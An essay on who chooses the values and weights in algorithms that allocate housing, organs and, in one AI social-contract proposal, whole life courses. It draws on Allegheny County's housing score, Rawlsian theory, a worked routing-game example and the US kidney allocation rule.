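# Who should set the values of algorithms that allocate social goods, and who should be able to veto them

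## What is a social contract encoded in software?

Algorithmic allocation means using a rule that software computes to decide who receives a social good, whether or not a person signs off on the result. Social goods are the benefits and burdens that a society distributes, such as organs, school places, housing, income support and opportunities. Public agencies already allocate some of them this way, and some authors want an AI to work out the terms on which a whole society lives together. An algorithmic social contract is the part of those terms that software states and applies. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a small part of one.

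### From county records to a housing offer

In 2019 about 800 housing units became available in the county, while more than 2,000 eligible homeless households went through assessment, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). Since August 2020 the department has ranked eligible households with the Allegheny Housing Assessment, a set of statistical models that gives each household a score from 1 to 10.

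*Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) traces the route an applicant takes. She contacts the county's intake office, where a worker confirms that she is homeless. Software then pulls the county's existing records of her shelter stays, criminal charges, days in jail, psychiatric and medical treatment, child-welfare referrals and benefits. In the current version, four models each predict the chance of one event over the next 12 months if she stays unhoused: a mental health inpatient stay, a jail booking, four or more emergency room visits, or another spell in a shelter or in contact with street outreach. The worker checks which programmes she is eligible for and adds her to their waiting lists. When a housing provider has a vacancy, a county coordinator refers someone from the top of the list.

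People's values shape every step of the process, starting before the software runs. Federal criteria determine who is eligible, and federal and local policy gives priority to chronically homeless people, families with children, young adults and veterans. These rules can outweigh the model. Cheng and colleagues found that the new scores were distributed similarly among Black and white clients and that staff decisions followed the scores more closely than before, but they found no evidence that the racial gap in who got served had narrowed. They attributed this partly to eligibility factors such as veteran status and partly to a backup questionnaire for people with limited records, which staff used about twice as often for white clients. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the tool's development, co-authored the study, so the finding can't be attributed to hostile critics.

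The next choice is what to measure. The models can learn only from events recorded in county data, and the mental health model counts only hospital stays paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The predicted harms do not include domestic violence (the county reserves beds for its victims) or a child's lost school year.

The objective, the quantity that an algorithm maximises or minimises, is also a choice. Allegheny gives homes to the people at greatest predicted risk, but it could have favoured those who would gain most from a home or those who had waited longest. The department argues that, for homelessness, the people at greatest risk are also those who would gain most, because housing effectively removes that risk. For the harms as a whole, it says only that the score offers a chance to reduce them if housing protects against them.

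Then someone has to set the weights, the numbers that determine how much each consideration counts. In 2025 an internal team added future homelessness to the score and gave it half of the total weight, with one-sixth for each of the other outcomes (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Allegheny Housing Assessment*, 2026). The model that predicts homelessness can add up to 15 points to the score, and each of the other models can add up to 5. For example, hypothetical applicant A is in the highest band for homelessness and a low band for everything else, and applicant B is the reverse.

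| Points | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Homelessness | 15 | 3 |
| Jail booking | 1 | 5 |
| Emergency room visits | 1 | 5 |
| Mental health inpatient stay | 1 | 5 |
| **Total with the 2025 weights** | **18** | **18** |
| Total if all four outcomes counted equally | 8 | 16 |
| Total with homelessness left out | 3 | 15 |

The two tie under the present weights. Under either of the alternatives B gets the home, on identical facts about both people.

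The real reweighting moved housing between groups. Among single applicants with the top score, women's share fell from 30 to 23 per cent, and among high-scoring families it fell from 83 to 71 per cent. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services explains that men in its data face a higher risk of homelessness in the following year (38 per cent, against 26 per cent for women) and concludes that the update does not substantially shift the allocation of resources. The update did make the score better at predicting homelessness, its new target. Accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.68, on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. But an accuracy figure cannot settle whether it is acceptable for single women to lose almost a quarter of their share of top scores.

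Limits are the cut-offs and conditions used with the score. Allegheny removes people from the waiting list if staff cannot reach them for 45 days and they are in neither a shelter nor an outreach programme. The *San Francisco Coordinated Entry Prioritization Memo* (2026), from the city's homelessness department (HSH), shows that cut-offs there differ by group and change with supply. From 28 January 2026 an adult needed at least 123 points out of 160 for general permanent supportive housing, and a veteran needed 90. The city expected more places for people aged 18 to 24 in rapid rehousing, a shorter-term form of help, so it moved their qualifying range for that programme from 115–122 points to 0–90. A young person with 100 points then qualified for neither programme, while one with 20 points could get rapid rehousing.

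Last comes the route of appeal. Allegheny applicants cannot opt out of the score where enough data exist, though staff can discuss a case among themselves and move someone up if the score seems to contradict what she told them. San Francisco has an administrative review, which a case manager, clinician or provider can start and the applicant cannot. Across the bay, Alameda County's *CE Grievance Policy* (2025) lets applicants themselves file a grievance, get a response and appeal. ("CE" is coordinated entry, the shared intake system that all three counties use.)

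### The social contract and the veil of ignorance

Social contract theorists try to explain what could justify rules like these to the people who live under them. The main theorists agree that authority needs more than force, but disagree about what counts as consent. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, associate explicit contracting with Thomas Hobbes, tacit obedience with John Locke, active participation with Jean-Jacques Rousseau and hypothetical consent with John Rawls. The housing applicant has not signed any agreement about weights, and it is hard to treat joining a queue as tacit consent when she has nowhere to sleep. That leaves active participation, or hypothetical consent, which depends on whether she would have agreed to the rule under fair conditions.

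Rawls described such conditions in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His *original position* is an imagined meeting at which people choose the basic rules of their society before they live under them. Suppose three people must agree on how to share 90 units of income, and the existing rule gives them 60, 20 and 10. The person with 60 would normally defend that rule, but in the original position nobody knows which share they will get, so nobody has a private reason to defend it.

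The *veil of ignorance* produces this effect by hiding from each person her class, talents, health and place in society. If a housing rule gives veterans a 90 per cent chance of a home and everyone else 20 per cent, a person behind the veil can know both figures but not which one applies to her. Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi disagreed about whether she may treat every place in society as equally likely to be hers.

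Rawls thought that people in this position would first secure equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and would then adopt the *difference principle*, which accepts inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. Suppose three people can have 10 each, or 12, 20 and 40, or 9, 30 and 60. The principle selects the second arrangement because its poorest member has 12, more than she would get under perfect equality. It rejects the third, despite its larger total of 99 against 72, because its poorest member has only 9.

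The underlying general rule, *maximin*, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. It can also be used for decisions that have little to do with income. In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Rahwan (2017) cites the philosopher Derek Leben's proposal to program self-driving cars this way, as if the person choosing did not know whether she was the passenger or the pedestrian. Suppose, for illustration, that swerving gives one of them a 90 per cent chance of survival and the other 30 per cent, while braking gives them 50 and 60 per cent. Under maximin, the car brakes because 50 is better than 30, even though swerving has the higher average.

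Allegheny's aim seems close to maximin, since the county also looks for the people in the worst position. But applying maximin requires ranking people's positions first, and A and B change places when the weights change. Rawls measured positions by an index of goods such as rights, opportunities and income, but somebody would still have to turn that index into points for jail bookings and nights in a shelter.

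### Society in the loop

Iyad Rahwan, then at the MIT Media Lab, asked who that somebody is in an August 2016 blog post and again in the 2017 paper. He starts from the "human in the loop", an engineering term for a person who supervises an automated process. He says the supervisor spots and corrects errors, and also gives people someone to hold responsible when the system does harm. That is enough for a narrow task. A pilot watching an autopilot, for example, doesn't have to ask what the passengers want, because they all want to land safely.

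Having a human in the loop stops being enough when the people affected want different things. Rahwan argues that society, not a supervisor, must then agree on how to trade one value against another, such as security against privacy, and on which groups get the benefits and which bear the burdens. He calls this "society in the loop", which he sums up as a human in the loop plus a social contract. It works at the pace of legislation, and the public gives feedback on the rules rather than on individual decisions.

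In Allegheny, the human in the loop is the coordinator who makes the final referral, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services stresses that the tool does not decide automatically. She can catch a wrong record, but she has no mandate to decide that homelessness should count for a third of the score instead of half. Cheng and colleagues point out that strict eligibility rules also leave her and her coworkers little room to move anyone on the list. Rahwan presents society in the loop as a matter for systems of very broad scope, such as millions of self-driving cars or the news feeds of a whole electorate. The housing score covers one service in one county, yet it still sets men's interests against women's. Conflict between the people affected therefore seems a better test than scale of whether a system needs society in the loop, and Rahwan's own contrast with "uncontested" goals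 suggests the same.

The second half of his proposal is monitoring whether the system keeps to what people agreed. Rahwan doesn't think reading source code achieves much, because discrimination often arises from the interaction of code and data. He would have auditors judge how a system behaves in real use, since software can detect a test and behave better during it, as Volkswagen's emissions controls did. Allegheny monitors its score by tracking drift in the data, holding back unusual scores until a person has checked them, and sharing score data with outside researchers. Most of this tests whether the models predict jail bookings as well as intended. Monitoring can't settle whether a jail booking *should* move someone up the queue, because that has to be decided in the agreement itself.

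Could ordinary people negotiate such an agreement? Rahwan takes seriously the journalist Walter Lippmann's warning that the public cannot be informed enough to make policy, but replies that experts still can't dictate what a society should value. Some evidence supports involving the public. In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) divided the design of a housing algorithm in an unnamed US county into eight stages, from formulating the problem to collecting feedback. They drew each stage as an unfinished comic strip and worked through the strips with county workers, service providers and people who were or had been homeless. Participants with no knowledge of AI made specific criticisms of the objective, the data and particular modelling choices. This shows that people can judge the parts of a model, but because the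 sessions were one-to-one, it doesn't show that they could agree on one.

Allegheny held five focus groups with homeless clients in early 2020, before the launch. Its published list of engagement meetings ends in May 2020, about five years before the new weights. The list may be incomplete, but nothing on it indicates that anyone asked clients whether homelessness should count for half.

### Who decides, and what people may do about the code

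Rahwan says what has to be negotiated but leaves open who should negotiate it. In 2022, Hutan Ashrafian proposed that an AI choose acceptable life courses for a whole society from behind a simulated veil. A life course is a whole life described by its stages and outcomes, such as schooling, work, health and length. He also left open "who decides the most appropriate set of life courses acceptable in an ideal society", whether the choice would fall to "a group or council of human representatives or representative humans", and whether "humans have a veto for these decisions".

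The second question depends on the difference between human representatives and a representative human. Human representatives form a body with authority to decide for a population, such as a parliament or a citizens' assembly. A representative human is a person, an average or even a simulation whose choices stand in for everyone else's. The veto in the third question is the power to stop a decision but not to choose what replaces it.

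Ashrafian also wanted any population under such a contract to be able to choose and change the algorithm. That demand covers several powers, and people can have one without the others. One is the power to *inspect* the code, weights, data or results well enough to judge them. Allegheny publishes its weights, but its documents conflict about race. The department's methodology report lists race among the candidate features for the models, while the department's FAQ from the same month states that the data exclude race. Another is the power to *change* the rule, which is more than correcting one result. An applicant who wins a grievance in Alameda County may get a better outcome without changing how the next applicant is scored.

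People may also want to reject the algorithm, either individually by refusing to be scored or collectively by making the agency withdraw it. The agency would still have to decide who gets the homes. Before 2020, Allegheny ranked people with a questionnaire that asked about self-harm, drug use and risky sex. Cheng and colleagues found that it tended to give white clients higher risk scores than Black clients.

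## How would an AI choose which lives are acceptable?

Allegheny and San Francisco use their housing scores to allocate one kind of help. *Engineering a social contract* (Ashrafian, 2022) proposes that an AI work out the distribution of whole lives and that a state turn the result into law. The paper opens with a fictional country of about 300 islands, Aipotue ("Eutopia" backwards), where the central islanders have long held most of the wealth and power. A new President wins an election by promising fair rule without human bias. Over the next twelve months, an AI system works through all the national data sets from behind a "veil of ignorance". Aipotue gets a social contract, new laws and a new social order, and politicians on neighbouring islands wonder who will be next.

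The islanders elect the President, but nobody in the story votes on the contract. The story also doesn't explain how the system tells a good life from a bad one, though the technical part of the paper gives a partial answer.

### Turning a life into a number

Ashrafian maps a life from birth to death as a series of stages with checkpoints. For example, the checkpoints could be five transitions he takes from the World Bank: learning, going to work, staying healthy, forming a family and exercising citizenship.

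To compare life courses he needs a measure, and his main example is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which health agencies use to measure the burden of disease. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. A person's total is the years she loses by dying early plus the years she lives with illness or disability. In standard practice, a year lived with illness or disability counts as only part of a year, depending on how severe the condition is.

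Suppose the benchmark is 80 years of life and each year with a certain condition counts as 0.2 of a lost year. Someone who dies at 70 after perfect health has a burden of 10 DALYs, where a lower total is better. So does someone who dies at 72 after ten years with the condition (8 + 2), or someone who lives to 80 and has the condition for 50 of those years.

### The two-route example

Once each life course has a burden, Ashrafian treats the distribution of people as a traffic problem. He adapts an example from the economist Arthur Pigou, in which travellers choose between two roads. In his version, the roads are two life courses from birth to death. Route 1, the "wide highway", has the same burden however many people take it. Route 2, the "narrow highway", is a short cut that gets congested because the people on it share limited resources. Ashrafian doesn't describe what either life contains,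 but Route 2 might be a profession whose excellent conditions get worse as more people enter it.

Route 1 always costs 10 DALYs. Route 2 costs 10 times the share of the population on it, so 1 DALY if a tenth of people take it and 10 if everyone does. If f is the share of people on Route 1, the average burden is:

10 × [f + (1 − f)²]

The first term covers the people on Route 1, who each bear the full 10. The second term is a square because the share on Route 2 determines both how many people bear the burden and how large it is. The average is lowest where the slope of this curve, 1 − 2(1 − f), is zero. This happens at f = ½, when half the population takes each route. People on Route 1 then bear 10 DALYs each, people on Route 2 bear 5, and the average is 7.5.

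If people could choose for themselves, they would all end up on Route 2 instead of dividing this way. Anyone on Route 1 bears 10 DALYs, and anyone on Route 2 bears fewer until everyone is on it, so people keep switching to Route 2 until everyone bears 10. Nobody can then do better by switching, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists call the ratio of the equilibrium total to the best possible total the "price of anarchy", and here it is 10 ÷ 7.5, or 4/3. Ashrafian also calls it the "veil of ignorance benefit".

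His account contains two slips. To illustrate congestion, he supposes that 75 per cent of people take Route 1 at 10 DALYs each and the other 25 per cent take Route 2 at 5 each. Under his own cost formula, the people on Route 2 would bear 2.5 each, and would bear 5 only if half the population took that route. He also expects the benefit to grow if costs are affine, meaning a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to traffic. But Roughgarden (2007), in the textbook chapter *Routing Games*, proves that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 on any network with affine costs, at least where each traveller is a negligible part of the traffic. The ratio can grow without limit when congestion sets in abruptly.

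The new name is a bigger problem than either slip. A veil of ignorance would make no difference in this example, because people have no positions in society until they take a route. They end up at 10 DALYs because each of them ignores the crowding she causes for the others. Even someone who knew nothing about herself would take Route 2, since it is never worse than Route 1. Roughgarden shows that if each person on Route 2 also had to bear the extra burden she imposes on others, free choice would lead to an even split, where her own 5 DALYs plus the 5 she adds for others equal the 10 on Route 1. The model therefore describes a failure of coordination, and an AI that solved it would not have removed anybody's bias.

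### The objective decides the society

Ashrafian minimises the average, but he could have given the software a different objective. The figures below come from applying his cost formula to a population of 100 and are not in his paper.

| Objective | People on Route 1 | Burden on Route 1 | Burden on Route 2 | Average burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average | 50 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Maximin | Any number | 10 | 0.1 to 10 | 7.5 to 10 |
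| Leximin | 1 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Strict equality | 0 | – | 10 | 10 |

Maximin ranks societies only by how well off their worst-off person is. If anyone takes Route 1, that person bears 10 DALYs, and if nobody does, everyone on Route 2 bears 10. Every possible society has the same worst position, so maximin ranks them all equally.

Leximin is maximin with a tie-break. When the worst-off are equally badly off in two societies, it compares the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. The second-worst burden is 9.9 if one person takes Route 1, but 10 if two people do. Leximin therefore sends exactly one person down Route 1, which spares each of the other 99 a tenth of a DALY, or about five weeks of healthy life.

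Under strict equality, everyone takes the same route. Nobody takes Route 1, although sending all 100 down it would be just as equal. The average is still 10, as it was under free choice.

So with the same data and the same two life courses, a state might assign 50 people to the worse life, or one person, or nobody. Ashrafian presents his system as Rawlsian and writes down the maximin function, but his routing calculation doesn't use it. The even split comes from minimising a total, and therefore an average. Roughgarden calls this "the utilitarian objective", and Rawls was arguing against utilitarianism.

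A defender could correctly point out that the even split harms nobody: the 50 people on Route 1 bear 10 DALYs each, as they would have under free choice, and the other 50 gain. But this result depends on the numbers in the example. Suppose Route 1 means 19 DALYs for each person who takes it. Free choice still puts everyone on Route 2 at 10, but the average is now lowest with five people on Route 1. The other 95 gain half a DALY each, 47.5 in total, while the five lose 9 each, 45 in total. The average improves by about nine days per person, and five people each lose nine years of healthy life. Maximin would forbid this. Roughgarden's *How Unfair is Optimal Routing?* begins with an example that has the same structure and calls the travellers on the slower road "martyrs".

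Leximin isn't quite what Rawls had in mind either. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, point out that he meant a least advantaged *group* and allowed gains and losses within it to offset each other. One definition he suggested was everyone with less than half the median income and wealth, though he admitted that any boundary would be partly ad hoc.

In the two-route example, the result depends heavily on the boundary of the worst-off group. If the group is the worst-off 20 people out of 100, its average burden is lowest with 10 people on Route 1. If it is the worst-off 60, its average burden is lowest with 30. In general, the number on Route 1 is half the size of the group, so a group that includes everyone gives the utilitarian result of 50. A government could get almost any number up to 50 by moving the boundary, and call each result Rawlsian. Tungodden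 and Vallentyne show that some natural boundaries, such as counting everyone below the average, move the principle back towards leximin, but someone still has to choose which boundary to use.

Designers may also end up maximising total welfare because it is easier to implement. In *Social Contracts for Non-Cooperative Games*, Davoust and Rovatsos (2020) prove that for any game a designer can find a social contract that leads self-interested players to the outcome with the highest social welfare, which in this field usually means the sum of everyone's payoffs. For any moral objective that differs significantly from social welfare, they find games in which no feasible contract does noticeably better than selfish behaviour. These results about incentives give no moral reason to prefer the sum.

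### What DALYs leave out of a life

Of the World Bank's five transitions, DALYs measure only health. A woman who never goes to school, never votes and spends forty years in prison has a DALY burden of zero if she stays healthy and lives to 80. Ashrafian mentions that a model could also measure happiness and wellness. Adding them would mean deciding how many DALYs a given amount of happiness is worth. Allegheny's team made the same kind of choice when it gave homelessness half of the score.

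The DALY also contains weights. Researchers usually get these figures, such as the 0.2 in the earlier example, from surveys. If the figure were 0.3, the person who has the condition for 50 years would have a burden of 15 instead of 10. She would then count as worse off than the person who died at 70, although nothing in either life had changed.

DALYs also fit badly with the theory Ashrafian wants to apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, the difference principle covers income, wealth and positions of power, and Rawls identified the least advantaged by their income. Critics such as Amartya Sen objected that this neglects people with serious disabilities. Rawls agreed that using the same index for them would be unfair, but he left their care to other principles. His principle was therefore not meant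 for ranking societies by disease burden.

Ashrafian's cost formula also has no term for freedom, although he lists freedom first among Rawls's requirements and wants algorithms that favour it over control. Rawls put equal basic liberties ahead of the difference principle and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later suggested that a just constitution would guarantee freedom of occupation. An authority that assigns people to life courses would have trouble respecting that freedom.

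### Who takes the worse route?

Suppose a society accepts the even split anyway. The formula sets the number at 50 but doesn't identify the people. In models of this type, as Roughgarden explains, a player's cost depends on her route and the traffic along it, not on who she is. The result is therefore the same whether the state chooses the 50 by lottery or takes them all from Aipotue's outer islands. Ashrafian doesn't discuss how the state would choose.

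It would also have to enforce the assignment, because anyone on Route 1 could almost halve her burden by moving to Route 2.

A lottery would at least give everyone the same prospects. Before the draw, each person's expected burden is 7.5 DALYs, which is better than the 10 under free choice. After the draw, half of the people bear twice as much as the other half. In *Average Unfairness in Routing Games*, Su, Alanqary and colleagues (2026) describe a measure for each point of view. "Loaded unfairness" divides the worst burden by the best, which gives 2 for the even split. "Average unfairness" divides the average burden by the best, which gives 1.5, and they relate it to a traveller who doesn't yet know which route she will get. They prefer average unfairness partly because a single outlier can dominate loaded unfairness.

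That seems reasonable for commuters, since someone who gets the slow road today may get the fast one tomorrow. But a person has only one life course, so whoever loses this draw has no later draws to make up for it. Telling her that her expected burden was 7.5 does little to justify an actual burden of 10.

The state could charge for Route 2 instead. If the fee matched the crowding each person causes, people would divide themselves evenly without being assigned a route. But the people on Route 1 would then tend to be those who couldn't afford the fee, and in Aipotue the central islanders have most of the money.

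Su and colleagues also give an example that suggests a better arrangement, in which people take turns. They join two of Pigou's networks end to end, so every traveller chooses between the slow road and the fast road twice. The total burden is lowest when half the traffic uses each road in both stretches. If the same people take the slow road both times, they bear twice as much as the rest. If everyone takes each road once, everyone bears the same amount and the total doesn't change. Applied to Ashrafian's numbers, a person would bear 5 DALYs for each half of a life spent on the wide road and 2.5 for each half on the narrow one, so with turn-taking everyone would bear 7.5. That society would be equal, with the lowest possible average burden and the lowest possible burden on the worst-off, so it would be acceptable under all four objectives in the table.

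Whether people can take turns depends on what the routes are. They can alternate night shifts or years in a crowded city, but they can't take turns going to school as children or dying young. The two-route model represents each life course as a single route from birth to death, which rules out turn-taking before the calculation begins. How finely to divide a life is a modelling decision, and here it matters as much as the choice of objective.

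### What the software needs from outside

The two-route model takes the available lives as given and distributes people between them. Ashrafian says that life courses are "selected" behind a veil before software compares them, but he leaves open who selects them. The selection matters because adding an option can leave everyone worse off, as in Braess's paradox, which he mentions. In Roughgarden's version, travellers have two routes, each with one stretch that gets congested and one that doesn't. They split evenly, and each trip takes 1.5 units of time. A planner then connects the midpoints of the two routes with a link that takes no time to cross. Everyone uses the link to travel on both congestible stretches and skip the others, and each trip now takes 2 units. By analogy, a state that opened up an attractive new career path could make every life in the country worse.

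Ashrafian acknowledges that little existing data is truly objective, and that the data his method needs might have to come from insurers, governments and surveys. He also concedes that he has made assumptions about how easily one can model "optimal life courses". In practice, he says, the method would require rebuilt digital systems and "population level behavioral interventions". Early in the paper he claims that current AI could produce an algorithmic social contract, but by the end he calls the use of current AI to govern large populations "technically uncertain".

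The uncertainty affects the answer. Suppose Route 2 stays pleasant until it is nearly full, so that its burden is 10 times the *fourth power* of the share of people on it. With half the population there, the burden is about 0.6 DALYs instead of 5. The average is now lowest with 33 people out of 100 on Route 1 instead of 50, and each of those 33 people bears about five times as much as each person on Route 2, instead of twice as much. To tell the two curves apart, a state would have to know how people's lives go at levels of crowding it may never have seen. A life course lasts for decades, but Allegheny's homelessness model looks only 12 months ahead, and even then its accuracy is closer to a coin toss than to perfection.

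More data and more capable AI could reduce this sort of doubt, but choosing the objective is a separate problem. It would remain even if everyone agreed that an AI may write a contract for people, and the other tools Ashrafian suggests don't solve it.

One option is Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a network. Each transition in a life, such as the step from school to an apprenticeship, would be a link with a length in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), and the algorithm would find the path with the smallest total. Whoever sets the lengths must first decide what makes one transition worse than another. Ashrafian calls this application "simplistic" for real lives.

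He uses gradient descent ascent to choose between rival societies, such as one with progressive taxation and one in which wealth is supposed to trickle down. This method adjusts some numbers to make a function smaller and others to make it larger. He turns to it because the choice between societies has more unknowns than equations, and so has no unique solution. For example, if two people share 90 units of income, any two shares that add up to 90 will do. If a programmer asks for the smaller share to be as large as possible, each person gets 45. If she asks for the first person's share to be as large as possible, that person gets all 90. The optimiser finds a unique answer only because the programmer has supplied the missing preference.

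The last tool is minimax. Ashrafian sets up a zero-sum game between the worst-off and the rest of society, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. He then uses John von Neumann's 1928 theorem that, in such games, the largest gain one player can guarantee equals the lowest limit the other can put on their own loss. This is an odd fit for Rawls, whose principle concerns inequalities that benefit both the worst-off and the better-off, because a zero-sum game can't have any. It is also an odd fit for Ashrafian's own description of a contest with "no losers, only different levels of winning". To protect the worst-off, he has to add a minimum standard of living, and von Neumann's theorem doesn't help decide how high it should be.

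## Whose values are in the algorithms that already allocate social goods?

Somebody has to give Ashrafian's software an objective before it can compare societies. Agencies that allocate organs have had to choose objectives for decades, and their records show who chose them, who objected and which patients gained or lost.

### Ranking people and adding up totals

"Local justice" is the political theorist Jon Elster's term for how particular institutions share out scarce goods and burdens. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, recommends Elster's work to computer scientists because he thinks they take most of their objectives from economics. They usually maximise the sum of everyone's welfare, and sometimes the welfare of the worst-off person or the product of everyone's welfare. Institutions that ration something often rank people instead.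 Some put the neediest first, some choose the people who will be best off afterwards, as a selective school may do, and others choose those who will gain most, as battlefield medics do. Das also mentions waiting time, lotteries and social status, but sets them aside to concentrate on principles where predictions can help most.

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and four patients, with invented figures:

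| Patient | Years of life without the kidney | Years with it | Gain | Years waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | 6 | 14 | 8 | 1 |
| Cora | 12 | 17 | 5 | 3 |
| Dev | 7 | 12 | 5 | 6 |

Ana gets the kidney if need decides, Ben if gain decides, Cora if the best outcome decides and Dev if waiting time decides.

Giving a single kidney to the patient who would gain the most years from it maximises the total years gained, but serving the biggest gainer first may not do so when there are two kidneys of different quality. Suppose one patient would gain 10 years from the better kidney and 9 from the other, while a second patient would gain 8 from the better kidney and 2 from the other. An institution that serves the biggest gainer first gives the first patient the better kidney, and the two patients gain 12 years in total. A program that maximises the total gives the better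 kidney to the second patient, and they gain 17.

Das doesn't think any one principle is right everywhere. He notes that organ agencies commonly treat the sickest first, even where treating people earlier might produce better results overall. He says they do this because the alternative leaves people feeling that society could abandon them, an effect that adding up patients' life years doesn't capture.

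Even a single agency may use several principles. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules for allocating deceased donors' organs in the United States. In 2012 it ranked liver patients by their risk of dying on the waiting list, and lung patients by both that risk and their risk of dying in the first year after surgery. It ranked kidney patients mainly by how long they had waited, according to OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System*.

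### The proposal to maximise life years

The best-documented debate over the values in an allocation algorithm is the one about the kidney rule. *Voices in the Code* (Robinson, 2022) uses interviews and unpublished archives to describe how patients, surgeons, data scientists and officials rewrote the rule between 2004 and 2014.

The old rule at first favoured patients whose tissue closely matched the donor's. As anti-rejection drugs improved, tissue matching counted for less and waiting time decided most cases. OPTN argued that this wasted kidneys, because some were likely to outlast their recipients, while young people received kidneys that would fail early and then needed another transplant. By July 2012, 92,696 people were on the waiting list.

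The first replacement OPTN considered was *life years from transplant*, or LYFT. For each available kidney, software would estimate how long each candidate would live with it and how long on dialysis, in which a machine does some of the kidneys' work. The difference would determine each candidate's priority, and Ben would come first under this rule.

In February 2007 hundreds of people met in Dallas to discuss LYFT. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses the system but doesn't run it, had simulated the effects by age. Robinson gave the figures on a panel transcribed in Hendrix (2023), an article also called *Voices in the Code*. Under LYFT, the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would rise from 7 to 23 per cent, and the share going to people in their fifties would fall by about half.

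Clive Grawe was a 54-year-old traffic engineer from Los Angeles with polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that slowly destroys the kidneys. He had looked after himself for decades and ran marathons, but he was close to needing dialysis. He argued that LYFT would punish him for having kept his kidneys working, because it would have given him a much better chance of a transplant if they had failed when he was young. His daughters had inherited the disease and would face the same problem.

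LYFT's priority for the young is hard to defend on the grounds that everyone is young once, because it would even out over a lifetime only if people were equally likely to need a kidney at 25 and at 55. People with polycystic disease typically reach kidney failure in their fifties, so they would have high priority before they needed a kidney and lose it at about the time they came to need one.

Robinson told the panel that LYFT would also have favoured people who were wealthier, whiter and healthier to begin with, since they tend to get more years from a kidney. *Allocating organs through algorithms and equitable access to transplantation* similarly argues that a rule that pursues only the greatest gain in healthy life expectancy gives African-American patients lower priority because their transplants are more likely to fail.

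It's less clear which objection defeated LYFT. Robinson gives much of the credit to Grawe and others who called it unfair, while OPTN gave complexity as the reason. A candidate's priority could change greatly from one kidney to the next, and hospitals said they couldn't keep everyone's medical tests up to date. OPTN was still consulting on LYFT in September 2008, 19 months after the Dallas meeting, so Grawe's speech can't have settled the matter by itself.

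### What the committee gave up

The next concept from OPTN's kidney committee, in 2011, would have reserved the best 20 per cent of kidneys for the 20 per cent of candidates with the longest expected survival, and offered the other kidneys first to candidates within 15 years of the donor's age. Critics said this broke the Age Discrimination Act, and according to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), the government was among them. The committee took legal advice and dropped age matching, though the idea still has supporters. *Fixing a Mismatch* argues that older patients turn down kidneys from donors their own age and wait for younger ones, which leaves fewer good kidneys for younger patients.

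The committee kept the part about the best 20 per cent, which it called longevity matching, and went back to waiting time for most other kidneys. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System* (2013), the slides for its board, compares the simulated results:

| Proposal | Life years gained annually | Share of transplants to people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT with national sharing | 34,026 | 10% |
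| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching and longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Longevity matching (adopted) | 8,380 | 52% |

People over 50 made up 63 per cent of the waiting list. The committee called the last row a "fair compromise", according to a report of its January meeting (OPTN, 2013).

The table shows that the adopted compromise gives up about 17,400 life years annually compared with LYFT and raises older people's share of transplants by 23 percentage points, a loss of about 760 life years per point. That rate is approximate because the proposals also differed in other ways. The committee never had to state an exchange rate between total benefit and older people's chances, but any proposal it chose would have implied one.

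### What the kidney rule favours

The new rule took effect in December 2014. Software first sorts candidates into categories and then ranks the people within each category by points. Its main components at that time were:

| Component | How it works | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | 1 point a year, counted from the start of dialysis even if the patient joined the list later | People who have been ill longest |
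| Longevity matching | The best 20% of kidneys go first to the 20% of adults with the longest expected survival | Mostly people aged 45 or under |
| Sensitisation | Up to 202 points, with regional or national priority for the hardest cases | People whose immune systems would reject most kidneys |
| Children's priority | An early place for kidneys in the best 35% | Patients under 18 |
| Living-donor priority | 4 points and an early place for most kidneys | People who once gave an organ themselves |
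| Tissue match | Up to 2 points, and an early place for the closest matches | People whose tissue resembles the donor's |
| Blood type | Opens some type A and AB kidneys to type B patients | Type B patients, 46% of whom were African American |
| Location | Local patients come before regional ones, and regional before national | People who live where kidneys are easier to get |

Most of the principles that Elster and Das describe appear in this table. Living-donor priority seems to rest on a different principle, desert, because it rewards a past donation regardless of the patient's current need or likely benefit.

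Sensitised patients have a strong claim of need. OPTN found that patients with no immune barrier received about 17 compatible offers a year, while those in the hardest-to-match group received 0.09, or roughly one every 11 years. The 202 points for sensitisation are worth as much as two centuries of waiting.

Longevity matching depends on the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival score, which uses age, years on dialysis, diabetes and earlier transplants. For a patient over 25 who is on dialysis, with no diabetes and no earlier transplant, the formula is:

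0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1)

If she hasn't started dialysis, 0.130 replaces the second term. A lower score means longer expected survival. A 50-year-old who isn't on dialysis scores 1.31, and a 40-year-old after five years of dialysis scores 1.27, so they rank almost equally. Each year of dialysis adds a point for waiting, but it also raises this score and so moves the patient away from the group that gets the best kidneys first.

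The legal objection had removed the comparison between the donor's and patient's ages, but the formula for allocating the best kidneys still included the patient's age. The committee stressed that the rule has no age limit, yet in the OPTN slides it put 97 per cent of candidates aged 18 to 25 in the fifth of candidates favoured for those kidneys, 10 per cent of those aged 46 to 55, and nobody older.

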